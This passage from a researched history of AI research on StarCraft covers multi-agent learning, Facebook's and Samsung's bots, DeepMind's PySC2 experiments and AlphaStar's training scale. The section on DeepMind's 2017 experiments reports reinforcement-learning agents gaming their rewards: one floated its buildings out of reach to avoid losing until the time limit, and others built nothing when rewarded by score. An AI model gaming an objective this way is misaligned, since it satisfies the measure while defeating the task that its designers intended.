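BiCNet also fought the built-in player. The table shows the share of 100 test games won by BiCNet, by units that learned independently, by the best of three other networks, and by the best script, including the built-in player's own:

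| Battle | Best script | Independent learning | Best other network | BiCNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Marines against 30 Zerglings | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 Marines on each side | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 15 Marines against 16 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 10 Marines against 13 Zerglings | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 15 Wraiths against 17 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

In the battle between groups of five Marines, independent units did far worse than BiCNet, because winning depends on concentrating fire. BiCNet led the best other network by three to seven percentage points, but with only 100 games per score, each of these leads could be due to chance.

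Peng and colleagues claimed "human-level coordination" in their paper's subtitle after watching BiCNet's battles, but nobody played against it. One Dragoon would draw the attention of an Ultralisk, a huge Zerg unit that fights at close range, while the other Dragoons shot the Ultralisk. In another battle, flying transports called Dropships picked up tanks that an Ultralisk was attacking and put them down elsewhere. Experienced players use these tactics, but seeing them in selected battles does not show that BiCNet chose them as skilfully as a person would. The researchers also simplified the problem by training BiCNet against an opponent that never changed its behaviour.

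### COMA's counterfactual baseline

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017), from the University of Oxford, addressed the credit problem more directly. Its method, COMA, estimates how well the team would have done if one unit had acted differently and all the others' actions had stayed the same.

Researchers could answer this by replaying the moment with a different action, but Brood War did not let them return to an exact position. COMA uses a critic to estimate the answer instead:

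1. During a training battle, each unit chooses an action using only what it has seen itself.
2. The critic, which sees the whole battle and every unit's action, estimates the team's future reward.
3. For each unit, the critic also estimates the reward for every other action that the unit could have taken.
4. The average of these estimates, weighted by how likely the unit was to choose each action, is the unit's baseline.
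5. Training makes an action more likely if its estimate is above the baseline, and less likely if it is below.

After training, the units no longer need the critic. The formula for unit a is

Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) · Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′))

Here s is the state of the battle, u is the actions that all the units chose, and Q is the critic's estimate of future reward. The sum covers every action u′ open to unit a. The probability that the unit chooses u′, given what it has seen and done so far (τᵃ), is πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ). The other units' actions, u⁻ᵃ, are the same in every term of the sum.

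Take a Marine with three options and some invented numbers:

| Action | Probability | Critic's estimate | Advantage over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot a damaged enemy | 0.5 | 100 | +14 |
| Shoot a healthy enemy | 0.3 | 80 | −6 |
| Retreat | 0.2 | 60 | −26 |

The baseline is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 86. If another Marine makes a mistake that lowers all three estimates by 40, the baseline also falls by 40, so the advantages stay the same and the first Marine is not punished for the other's mistake.

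Foerster and colleagues made the battles harder by letting each unit see only as far as its weapon could reach. Units could no longer order an attack on a distant enemy and let the game find the way. The opponent was again the built-in player. These are the percentages of battles won:

| Battle, same units on each side | Script | Best independent learning | COMA, average | COMA, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
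| 3 Marines | 35 | 56 | 87 | 98 |
| 5 Marines | 66 | 63 | 81 | 95 |
| 5 Wraiths | 70 | 57 | 82 | 98 |
| 2 Dragoons and 3 Zealots | 63 | 27 | 47 | 65 |

The script moved forward and attacked one enemy at a time. With five Marines and a full view, it won 98% of its battles, so limited sight accounts for much of the difficulty. COMA won more often than independent learning in all four types of battle, but its average win rate was lower than the script's when the armies contained two types of unit.

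To isolate the baseline's effect, Foerster and colleagues trained a version that kept the critic that saw the whole game state but gave every unit the same baseline. It won 71% of battles with five Marines on each side, compared with COMA's 81%, and also did worse than COMA in the other three types of battle.

Researchers studying how teams of agents learn continued to use such battles. *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (2019) calls them a standard testbed and takes most of its settings from COMA.

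### Why winning battles was not enough

Usunier and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the methods of the time could not learn to control the full game. If a program gives commands every nine frames, a 30-second battle has 80 decision points and a 15-minute game has 2,400.

The reward is also much harder to use in a full game than in a battle. In a battle, a program can be rewarded for each hit immediately. Damage is a poor guide in a full game, where building workers or a second base deals no damage at first but may decide the outcome much later. The only fully reliable reward is the result, but a program that acts at random will almost never win, because it would have to gather minerals, put up the right buildings in order, train an army and find the enemy by chance.

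Hidden information adds to the difficulty of a full game. COMA's units could see only a short distance, but their task did not include working out what the opponent was building several minutes before it attacked. The networks' performance also depended on which battles they had trained on, as Usunier and colleagues' tests with 18 and 20 Marines show. In a full game, almost every battle has a new combination of units and terrain, and not all opponents behave like the built-in player.

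### CherryPi, Facebook's full-game bot

Facebook entered the bot competitions in 2017 with CherryPi, a Zerg bot that relied mostly on hand-written rules. A team of eight managed the bot, according to Firstpost's *Facebook's first AI bot for StarCraft Brood War lost*.

Čertický and colleagues describe CherryPi as a collection of modules that communicate through a "blackboard", a shared memory that each module can read and write. A typical message contains some units, a position and a command, and it can give probabilities instead of a definite choice. For example, one module might post a request for an attack on a base, and other modules would select the Zerglings and the route. CherryPi's developers could replace any module with a learned one without rewriting the rest.

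Other parts of CherryPi resembled earlier bots:

- **Production.** Build orders add requests to a queue, in order of priority. The bot saves resources so that it can start each building as soon as it needs it.
- **Fighting.** The bot divides its units into groups and simulates each battle, assuming that enemies attack whatever is closest. If it expects to lose, it retreats along the least dangerous route.
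- **Strategy.** Like UAlbertaBot, CherryPi uses the UCB1 formula to choose from a fixed list of strategies.

CherryPi finished sixth of 28 at AIIDE in 2017, winning 69.1% of its games. The top three each won more than 81%, and WIRED's *Facebook Loses The StarCraft War For AI Bots* pointed out that all three were made by lone hobbyists. Synnaeve told the magazine that CherryPi was a "baseline" for future research. Facebook had also helped pay for the competition's computers. That year the organisers added support for graphics processors, which run neural networks much faster than ordinary processors, but no bot used it.

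A few months later, CherryPi won SSCAIT's mixed division by beating Marian Devecka's KillerBot 4–2, after losing to it 0–3 earlier. According to Čertický and colleagues, CherryPi won the final by using its experience from those first games. It selected strategies with UCB1, so it could learn which ones to avoid even from games it lost. But six games are far too few to show that CherryPi was the better bot.

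### Predicting what the fog hides

In 2018 the Facebook group tested two learned additions to its bot. One of them, the defogger by Synnaeve and colleagues, predicts which enemy units are on the map, including those under the fog of war. The group trained it on about 59,000 games from its *STARDATA* collection.

The defogger divides the map into a grid of up to 16 × 16 cells and estimates how many units of each type are in each cell. Its convolutional neural network detects patterns among neighbouring cells, and its recurrent neural network carries information forward over time, so a building the player scouted minutes ago still affects the prediction.

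Synnaeve and colleagues compared it with simple rules like those in most bots, such as assuming that a unit remains where the player last saw it. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the units and rarely predicts units that are not there. A perfect score is 1:

| What the method predicts | Best rule, 5 seconds ahead | Defogger, 5 seconds ahead | Best rule, 30 seconds ahead | Defogger, 30 seconds ahead |
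|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units in each cell | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| All enemy units in each cell | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Types of enemy building | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The rules already predicted buildings well, because buildings rarely move and a bot can look up their requirements in the technology tree. The defogger's main advantage was in predicting where units had gone.

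The group then gave these predictions to its own rule-based Zerg bot. It played 1,820 games in each setting against Terran and Protoss bots, including Iron, LetaBot and tscmoo. With normal vision, it won 61% of its games. With extra information, it won the following percentages:

| Source of information | Used for tactics | Used for production | Used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole map, without fog | 57 | 66 | 72 |
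| Defogger, present moment | 57 | 62 | 59 |
| Defogger, 5 seconds ahead | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| Defogger, 30 seconds ahead | 50 | 59 | 49 |

The improvement from 61% to 66% is probably real, because chance would rarely produce a five-point difference in this many games. But it is the best of nine results with the defogger, so it may overstate the benefit somewhat.

The best predictions helped the bot's production as much as seeing the whole map did, but they did not help its tactics and often harmed them. If the defogger underestimated the enemy, the bot attacked, then retreated if the defogger overestimated the enemy a few seconds later, losing units for nothing. Production suffers less from such errors, since a bot that builds one unit too many can correct this with its next order. The group had also tuned the bot's rules for normal vision and did not adjust them for the test.

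### Learning when to change strategy

The other addition chose among CherryPi's 25 scripted build orders during a game. In *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, Gehring, Ju and colleagues trained a recurrent network to estimate, every five seconds, how likely the bot was to win with each build order. The bot switched if another build order's estimated chance of winning was at least one percentage point higher. It kept its opening for the first six minutes unless it detected a rush.

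The group trained the network in two stages. The bot first played 2.8 million games in which it changed build orders at random, and the network learned from these games how each kind of change tended to turn out. The bot then played more games in which it chose build orders based on the network's output, with occasional random changes, while training continued.

Some versions of the network also had to predict the opponent's true number of units during training, when the researchers could lift the fog. They hoped that this would teach it to infer the opponent's plans. The group trained four versions, and they won the following shares of their games:

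| Opponents | No changes of build order | Four versions of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Bots from the training games | 79.3% | 87.8% to 88.8% |
| Locutus, not in training | 38.7% | 57.9% to 63.5% |
| McRave, not in training | 55.6% | 69.3% to 72.5% |

Choosing when to switch helped even against two bots that the network had never played. The extra prediction task made no clear difference to the win rates.

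The gain in a competition would probably be smaller. The test games started with every available build order, including poor ones, whereas in a competition CherryPi could use UCB1 to avoid openings that had failed against the same opponent. The bots also could not learn between test games, so opponents could not adapt to the new behaviour.

This was reinforcement learning in the full game, but scripts handled base building and combat, so the network had only a small part of the work to do.

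### SAIDA wins in 2018

SAIDA, a Terran bot from the Korean technology company Samsung SDS, won AIIDE in 2018, and CherryPi came second. Samsung SDS reports that SAIDA won 2,484 games and lost 106, a win rate of 96%. The previous year's winner had won 83% of its games.

Samsung SDS's bot SAIDA grew out of an employee programming contest that used StarCraft as its subject in 2017. Some of the best entrants then persuaded the company to let them write a bot. The team's page about it, *SAIDA*, says that eight developers began work in January 2018. They started from UAlbertaBot and completely restructured it.

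SAIDA scouted with units and with scans, which let a Terran player briefly reveal any part of the map. Unlike most bots of the time, it adapted its strategy and mix of units to what it found. It also used this information to time its attacks.

Accounts differ on how much of this SAIDA learned. MIT Technology Review reported that the developers had written its responses to different opponents by hand, and that their reinforcement learning was not ready for the competition. Samsung SDS said it had applied machine learning to 110,000 professional replays. These accounts may both be true. According to the notes Samsung SDS published with the code, SAIDA used a learned model to time its main attack. It could still have used hand-written rules to choose its strategy.

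Opponents could predict that SAIDA would usually build an early Factory, which produces tanks and other vehicles, but this helped them little. According to *AIIDE 2018 what Steamhammer learned*, Steamhammer won only three games against it in 100 rounds. Aiur won four of the 93 games that *AIIDE 2018 what AIUR learned* counts, and used an early Dark Templar attack in all four wins.

### People, code and computing power

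Several members of Facebook's group already knew the Brood War competitions well. Synnaeve had worked on BroodwarBotQ as a doctoral student. By 2018, Vegard Mella, who wrote tscmoo, and Dan Gant, who wrote PurpleWave, were also working at Facebook. Both co-authored the defogger and strategy-selection papers.

Another successful bot author, Sijia Xu, who wrote Overkill, later entered a bot called LastOrder for the Chinese video company Bilibili, according to Churchill and Kelly. Samsung instead formed a team from its own employees.

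The companies also relied on the community's earlier work. Samsung used UAlbertaBot's code, and Facebook trained its strategy network against dozens of bots that hobbyists and researchers had published. Florian Richoux, who wrote Aiur, co-authored TorchCraft.

By the end of 2018, company resources had changed the results, at least at AIIDE. Hobbyists took the first three places in 2017, and companies took the first two in 2018. Samsung could assign eight developers to one bot for most of a year. Facebook used 2.8 million training games, about 67 times the number played in the entire 2017 AIIDE competition.

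Teams could still do well without a large budget. In 2018, the group that came third at AIIDE had adapted existing code in six weeks, and Locutus, a bot from Denmark, won CIG. SAIDA achieved the best result by relying largely on its developers' rules, although other bots used deep learning more ambitiously.

In August 2017, Churchill guessed in WIRED's *Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft* that a bot would need another five years to beat a human. SAIDA's developers hoped to defeat a professional player, but after their bot's victory in 2018, Churchill still thought the best professionals were far ahead.

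## Research on StarCraft II before AlphaStar, 2016 to 2018

StarCraft II came out in 2010, but researchers hardly used it for the next six years. Its licence forbade bots, reverse engineering and software that reads the game's memory. *2017 Starcraft AI Competition* (Churchill and Kelly, 2017) cites these restrictions to explain why AIIDE still used Brood War. A library like BWAPI would have broken all three rules. Researchers could let two armies fight on their own, as Helmke, Kreymer and Wiegand did in 2012, but had no approved way to connect a program that gave orders.

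### What Blizzard and DeepMind released

On 4 November 2016, at Blizzard's fan convention in California, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that they would open StarCraft II to researchers. In *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, Vinyals (2016) credited the Brood War community's work. He also wrote that programs should keep to a human rate of actions per minute, because fast control does not necessarily demonstrate intelligence.

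The release followed in August 2017 under the name SC2LE, the StarCraft II Learning Environment. It contained:

- an official programming interface, with a Linux version that researchers could run in many copies on servers
- PySC2, a free library from DeepMind that connects learning programs written in Python to the game
- seven mini-games, each of which practises one part of StarCraft II
- anonymised replays from Blizzard's online ladder.

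According to Shacknews' *Google's Deepmind And Blizzard Release StarCraft 2 API*, the replay collection started with 65,000 games and was due to pass half a million within weeks. WIRED reported that it would then grow by about half a million games a month. Earlier, Brood War researchers had to gather their replays from fan websites.

The interface offers two ways to play. The "raw" one, like BWAPI, gives the program a list of all visible units and lets it command each one directly. The other imitates what a person sees and does. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) used the second way for their experiments because they considered the raw interface cheating in any comparison with people. The second way also made learning from human replays simpler.

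AIIDE stayed with Brood War even after the release. Churchill writes that the new interface still lacked functions that the competition needed.

### Seeing in layers and acting by clicks

PySC2 presents the game to a program as a stack of grids called feature layers. Separate layers show the type, health and owner of the unit at each point, and the height of the ground. One set of layers covers the minimap, a coarse view of the whole map, and a more detailed set covers the part under the camera. The program has to move the camera to get a detailed view of another area. It also receives some numbers, such as its minerals and gas. DeepMind's researchers tried playing from these layers themselves and found that grids of 64 × 64 points were enough to select and control single Zerglings.

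Each action in PySC2 consists of a type and its arguments. There are about 300 types and 13 kinds of argument. The type "move", for example, takes a destination and a yes-or-no value for whether to finish earlier orders first. A person would give the same order by pressing a key, perhaps holding down another, and clicking. As in the normal game, the program must select a unit before moving it.

DeepMind puts the number of possible actions at roughly 100 million, even on a small screen of 84 × 84 points. Drawing a rectangle to select units would account for nearly all of them. It takes two corners and a choice of whether to keep the current selection, which gives

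2 × (84 × 84)² ≈ 99.6 million.

A network cannot reasonably give a separate probability to each of these. Vinyals and colleagues therefore had their networks choose every part of an action separately:

π(a | s) = π(a⁰ | s) · π(a¹ | s) · π(a² | s) · …

Here s is the information the program receives about the game, a⁰ is the type of action, and a¹, a² and so on are the arguments. For the rectangle, the network needs only 2 + 7,056 + 7,056 = 14,114 probabilities. The drawback is that the choice of where to click doesn't depend on which type of action was chosen. Another version avoids this by choosing the parts in order, so that each depends on those before it, but the researchers tried it only when predicting human actions from replays.

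### No wins in the full game

StarCraft II has a built-in computer player with ten difficulty levels, all of which follow hand-written rules. Levels 1 to 7 play fairly. Level 8 sees the whole map, level 9 receives extra resources, and level 10, "Insane", also cheats and is stronger still.

Vinyals and colleagues trained three networks against the easiest level of the game's built-in AI, in Terran-versus-Terran games on the tournament map Abyssal Reef. They adapted the first network from work on Atari games. The second, FullyConv, preserves the layout of the screen from input to output, which makes it easier to relate a click to what is at that spot on the screen. The third adds a memory to FullyConv.

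All three learned by a standard method called A3C. The network plays many games at once and estimates the reward to expect from each position. If an action leads to more reward than estimated, training makes that action more likely. The researchers trained each network 100 times with different settings. Each run lasted 600 million actions, one every eight frames, which would take almost seven years at the game's usual online speed.

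None of the networks learned to win a game. When the only reward was for the game's result, the most successful one learned to avoid losing by lifting its Terran buildings off the ground and moving them out of reach until the 30-minute limit. The researchers also tried rewarding increases in the game's own score, which counts resources, units and buildings. Most networks then left their first workers mining and built nothing.

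Vinyals explained in his interview with Groot why an untrained program rarely does anything good enough to learn from. It moves the camera away from its base and may never move it back. If it does move the camera back by luck, its next action may be to select all the workers and send them away.

Learning from replays looked more promising. Vinyals and colleagues trained similar networks on 800,000 games to predict the winner and the player's next action. Fewer than 1% of the games came from top players. FullyConv predicted the winner correctly 64% of the time, using only what one player could see at a single moment. It predicted the type of the next action correctly 38% of the time, but the point on the screen only 9.5% of the time. Choosing the parts of each action in order raised the accuracy for screen points to 10.5%.

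A network trained this way then played the full game, where it built more Marines than any of the reinforcement learning networks had in a mini-game devoted solely to that task. The researchers measured the units it built, not whether it won.

### The seven mini-games

The mini-games give a reward for each small success, so a program does not have to wait until the end of a long game for feedback. In one, nine Marines face four Roaches, which are Zerg ground units that shoot. The player gets 10 points for killing a Roach and loses 1 for each Marine that dies. Whenever all the Roaches are dead, four more appear, along with five new Marines.

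In June 2018 another DeepMind group reported much higher scores. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a network that could relate objects to each other wherever they are. An ordinary convolutional layer combines only neighbouring points, so information about two distant Marines has to pass through many layers before it meets. Their network uses self-attention instead:

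1. It reduces the game's grids to 8 × 8 cells and treats each cell as an object.
2. For each cell i it calculates three lists of numbers: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ.
3. It compares each cell's query with every cell's key. The better they match, the greater the weight wᵢⱼ that cell i gives to cell j.
4. It adds up the values of all the cells in proportion to these weights, and uses the result to update cell i.

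In symbols, the result for cell i is

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

and d is the length of the keys. Training determines how the network calculates the queries, keys and values, and so which objects it relates.

The group also trained a control network with ordinary convolutional layers in place of self-attention. This table compares average scores. The novice was a game tester at DeepMind, and the grandmaster was a player from StarCraft II's top league:

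| Mini-game | Novice | Grandmaster | Best 2017 network | Control, 2018 | Self-attention, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a Marine to a beacon | 26 | 28 | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| Collect minerals with two Marines | 133 | 177 | 104 | 187 | 196 |
| Find and kill Zerglings | 46 | 61 | 49 | 61 | 62 |
| Defeat Roaches | 41 | 215 | 101 | 295 | 303 |
| Defeat Zerglings and Banelings | 729 | 727 | 96 | 602 | 736 |
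| Gather minerals and gas | 6,880 | 7,566 | 3,978 | 5,055 | 4,906 |
| Build Marines | 138 | 133 | 6 | 120 | 123 |

The self-attention network beat the grandmaster in four mini-games, but self-attention accounts for little of the progress since 2017. The control network, which lacked self-attention, improved nearly as much and scored higher at gathering minerals and gas. Zambaldi and colleagues attribute the shared improvement to a better learning algorithm, more careful tuning and longer training, among other changes. Each 2018 network trained for 10 billion steps. Self-attention made a large difference only in the mini-game against Zerglings and Banelings. Banelings are Zerg units that explode on contact.

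The networks were compared with only two people, a novice and a grandmaster. Both players did better at gathering resources and building Marines, the two tasks most like the full game.

Networks could also score highly without learning a task as a person would. In the mineral game, the obvious approach is to send the two Marines to different places. Vinyals told Groot that an agent instead moved both with the Patrol command, which keeps the distance between them constant, so that together they collected more minerals. He had not known that Patrol did this. Zambaldi and colleagues trained networks with two Marines and tested them on versions of the game with more Marines. The best self-attention network adapted better than the control, but the results varied too much between training runs to be conclusive.

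### TStarBots

Three groups made the full game manageable in 2018 by writing macro actions, ready-made sequences of commands that a network can choose as a single step. The Chinese company Tencent used them most extensively. Its paper *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun et al., 2018) presented two bots that played only Zerg against Zerg on the map Abyssal Reef.

TStarBot1 had 165 macro actions, of which 65 covered buildings, units, upgrades and resources. To build a Spawning Pool, for example, the program picked a random Drone and a random valid site, because neither choice matters much. The other 100 actions were for fighting. The researchers divided the map into nine zones, added the whole map as a tenth, and wrote an action for sending the soldiers in any zone to attack any zone. Each soldier followed fixed rules, shooting at the closest enemy and retreating when badly hurt. To speed up learning, the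 researchers used only three of the fighting actions in their experiments, which left 68 macro actions.

A network chose one macro action about every two seconds, so a game took 300 to 1,200 decisions. The only reward was the game's result. The network trained against levels 1, 2, 4, 6, 9 and 10 of the game's built-in AI. Training took one to two days, with 3,840 processors running 1,920 games at once and one graphics processor updating the network. It needed about 60,000 games to reach a 75% win rate against level 2, and about 7 million against level 10.

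The macro actions accounted for much of the performance. An agent that chose among them at random scored 13.3% against level 1, with a tie counting as half a win. DeepMind's networks had not beaten that level once after 600 million actions, though they played a different race.

TStarBot2 followed hand-written rules, organized in modules like UAlbertaBot's, and did not learn. It did slightly better than TStarBot1 against the built-in player, but when the two bots met, TStarBot1 always won with an early Zergling rush, which TStarBot2 had no rules to stop.

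Sun and colleagues also arranged 20 informal games between their bots and people in the Platinum and Diamond leagues, whom they place roughly between the top 50% and the top 30% of players. TStarBot1 won 2 of 11 games and TStarBot2 won 2 of 9. Once a player had noticed that TStarBot1 tended to rush, the bot lost every time, as Brood War bots had against people who recognized their habits.

### Macro actions from replays

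In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), Pang, Liu and colleagues at Nanjing University took their macro actions from expert replays. A program searched the replays for common sequences of commands, such as selecting a worker, building a Pylon and sending the worker back to the minerals. The researchers removed duplicates and meaningless sequences, then wrote code to carry out the rest.

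"On Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft" (2018) describes an agent with two layers. Every eight seconds, a controller selects one of two networks, one for managing the base and one for fighting. The selected network then chooses one macro action, a short sequence of basic game actions, every second. The agent played Protoss against Terran on Simple64, a small map. It built no second base and only two types of combat unit: Zealots, which fight at close range, and Stalkers, which shoot from a distance.

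The group trained it within days on a single machine with four graphics processors and 48 processor threads, a small fraction of Tencent's computing power. Training started against easy opponents and moved up to level 7, because training against level 7 from the start worked poorly. The two layers also helped against level 7, but against weak opponents a single network with the same macro actions did almost as well.

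Pang and colleagues compared three ways of fighting. The first always attacked a fixed list of places where enemy bases could be. The second used a network to choose targets, but it often failed to find the last enemy building, so many of its games ended in ties. The third, which did best against level 7, let the network choose but could switch to the fixed list.

### A modular agent trained against itself

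*Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that divided the work among modules, as many Brood War bots did. The group, at the University of California, Berkeley, trained networks for only two decisions: what to build, every five seconds, and where to send the whole army, every ten. Scripts managed the workers, the scouts and the details of fighting, and also supplied macro actions, such as one that finds a free site, moves the camera there and builds a Hatchery. For the first two minutes, the agent followed a build order from a website for players.

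The agent played Zerg against Zerg, and trained on Abyssal Reef with 18 parallel processes on ordinary processors. Its opponents were earlier versions of itself and some scripted agents, so it never met the built-in player before the tests. Its reward at each step was the change in its lead in supply, the combined size of army and workforce:

rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₋₁

where dₜ is its supply minus the opponent's. Over a game, these rewards add up to the final lead, but the agent does not have to wait until the end to learn whether it is doing well.

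Training the two networks in turn worked much better than training them together. The agent won 87% of its games against level 5 when the group trained each network separately first and then alternated between them, compared with 35% for the best version with joint training. In joint training, each network has to adapt to the other while the other is also changing.

The agent trained without fog of war. In tests with fog, it used Overlords to scout the map and another network to estimate where hidden enemies were. Its average win rate was ten percentage points higher with fog than without. Lee and colleagues suggest that missing information hurt the built-in player more, which could also see everything in games without fog.

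### Win rates by level

The table shows the percentage of games that each system won. For Pang and colleagues' agent, it gives the version that combined the network with the fixed list:

| Built-in level | TStarBot1 | TStarBot2 | Nanjing agent | Berkeley agent, no fog | Berkeley agent, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | – |
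| 4 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 84 | 95 |
| 5 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 94 |
| 6 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 57 | 50 |
| 7 | 90 | 99 | 93 | 31 | 60 |
| 8 (sees the whole map) | 99 | 100 | 74 | – | – |
| 9 (extra resources) | 97 | 98 | 71 | – | – |
| 10 ("Insane") | 81 | 90 | 43 | – | – |

These columns can't be used to rank the methods because the test conditions differed. Tencent counted ties as half a win, and its learning bot had trained against most of these levels, including two that cheat. The Nanjing agent had not played against levels 8 to 10 before testing, and the Berkeley agent had not played against any of the ten. Against level 10, Pang and colleagues' simple fixed list won 60% of its games, more than their version with a network.

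### CommandCenter and the hobbyist ladder

Hobbyists mostly kept writing rule-based bots. Many began with CommandCenter, Churchill's bot for both Brood War and StarCraft II. Churchill explains that it wraps BWAPI and Blizzard's interface in a common set of functions. A programmer can write one instruction to build or attack, and CommandCenter translates it for whichever game is running. It contains little strategy, because he meant it as a starting point for other people's bots. He had also advised DeepMind on the raw interface.

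By October 2017 a programmer called Mirith had adapted CommandCenter to play Zerg. The new bot built two bases, then sent Roaches and Queens through a tunnel into the enemy's main base. Mirith wrote that it should beat the easy built-in player every time.

Bot authors also needed opponents. A programmer known as Cryptyc wrote a server that ran games between StarCraft II bots, and hobbyists set up a ladder like SSCAIT's for Brood War. The home page of the interface's code, Blizzard's *s2client-proto*, links to two such ladders, SC2AI and AI Arena, and describes both as unofficial. The University of Alberta ran a student tournament on a modified version of Cryptyc's server, according to *BetaStar*, willfenton's page for the winning bot.

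### The position in December 2018

Learning programs could now beat the built-in AI in a full game, even at difficulty levels that let it cheat, but only by using actions that people had prepared for them. Each system played only one matchup, such as Zerg against Zerg. Only Lee and colleagues tested their system on unfamiliar maps, where its win rate against the level 5 built-in AI fell from 87% to about 80%. Tencent's bots also controlled every unit directly, without a camera, which DeepMind's researchers had ruled out for fair comparisons with people.

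None of the three groups reported a game against a professional. The only games they reported against people were 20 against Platinum and Diamond players, of which the bots won four. These results suggest that beating level 10 was a poor predictor of how well a bot would play against a person who could adapt.

In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues proposed training a network to imitate human players, then improving it by reinforcement learning with winning as the goal. None of the three full-game systems used this approach, but DeepMind later did with AlphaStar.

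## AlphaStar and the earlier work compared in scale

In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar played private test matches against two StarCraft II professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won both 5–0. Wünsch normally plays Zerg but used Protoss. DeepMind announced the results on 24 January 2019 in *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes Komincz as one of the ten strongest Protoss players. This version of the program could only play Protoss against Protoss on one map. DeepMind then changed it considerably and that autumn published a second version in *Nature* that played all three races.

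### Imitation, then a league of opponents

Both versions began by imitating human players, then improved by reinforcement learning against other versions of AlphaStar. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained the second version:

1. A network learned to predict human actions from 971,000 replays by the top 22% of players. The researchers also summarised each player's strategy in a statistic, z, which covered the first 20 units and buildings and what the player made over the whole game. The network usually received z as an extra input, so it learned to carry out a given strategy.
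2. The network trained further on 16,000 winning games by very strong players.
3. Copies of the network then played each other, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.
4. To preserve human strategies, the researchers sometimes rewarded a copy for following a z from a human game. They also penalised it if its action probabilities moved far from those of the imitation network.

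A program that only plays against its latest self can cycle through the same strategies, because it forgets how to beat older ones while learning to beat newer ones. DeepMind therefore trained 12 agents together in a league. Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat every opponent. Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* post of October 2019 compares the exploiters to practice partners who try to expose a friend's flaws. DeepMind regularly added frozen copies of all the agents to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

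In half its games, a main agent met a frozen player B with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the agent's win rate against B, and p controls how strongly the formula favours difficult opponents. Suppose that p is 2 and that the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it meets them in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. If an exploiter finds a strategy that beats the agent, the agent has to face that strategy repeatedly until it can cope.

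DeepMind tested the second version on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, under anonymous accounts. Its rating placed it above 99.8% of ranked players in Europe.

### People, games and machines

In this table, a TPU (tensor processing unit) is Google's own processor for neural networks. The competition figures come from Čertický and colleagues, and the largest collection of Brood War replays is Facebook's *STARDATA*:

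| | AIIDE, CIG and SSCAIT, 2010–2017 | AlphaStar, first version | AlphaStar, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 594 entries, many from returning bots | Team of 40 | 42 authors |
| Game | Brood War, all races | StarCraft II, Protoss against Protoss | StarCraft II, all races |
| Human replays | 65,646 in the largest collection | Not stated | 971,000 |
| Games | About 172,800 in total | Up to 200 years of play per agent | 192,000 at once |
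| Hardware | 14 virtual machines (AIIDE 2017) | 16 TPUs per agent | 384 TPUs and about 50,000 processor cores |
| Duration | Two weeks (AIIDE 2017) | 14 days | 44 days |

Each of the 12 agents in the second version played 16,000 games at the same time, which makes 192,000. The yearly totals for the three competitions add up to

107,769 (AIIDE) + 52,537 (CIG) + 12,498 (SSCAIT) = 172,804.

AlphaStar therefore had more games in progress at any moment than the three competitions had played in eight years. Some of the yearly totals contain errors, but correcting them would change the sum by less than 2%.

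The number of games that AlphaStar played in all 44 days was far higher. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, describe a later Tencent agent that played 25.7 million training games in 57 days. They calculate that AlphaStar generated data 73 times as fast. If the games were equally long, AlphaStar played about

25.7 million × 73 × 44/57 ≈ 1.4 billion games.

An estimate based on playing time gives about half as many games. Each agent processed 50,000 steps per second and used each step twice, so it needed 25,000 new steps per second, each covering about 0.37 seconds of play. Over 44 days, this comes to roughly 1,100 years of play per agent, and roughly 700 million ten-minute games for the whole league. By these estimates, AlphaStar played 4,000 to 8,000 times as many games as the competitions.

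The difference in hardware is similarly large. The Tournament Manager needs two computers for each game, so AIIDE's 14 virtual machines could run at most seven games at once. They ran for 196 machine-days, while AlphaStar's 384 TPUs ran for 16,896 TPU-days, 86 times as many. The actual gap is larger, because a TPU calculates much faster than an ordinary virtual machine and the TPU count leaves out the processors that ran AlphaStar's games.

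The teams differed much less in size. AlphaStar's 42 authors included managers and one professional player, Wünsch. Cpac had a team of 13, and Facebook and Samsung each had eight people working on their bots. But many of the best competition bots had a single author.

### Games the totals leave out

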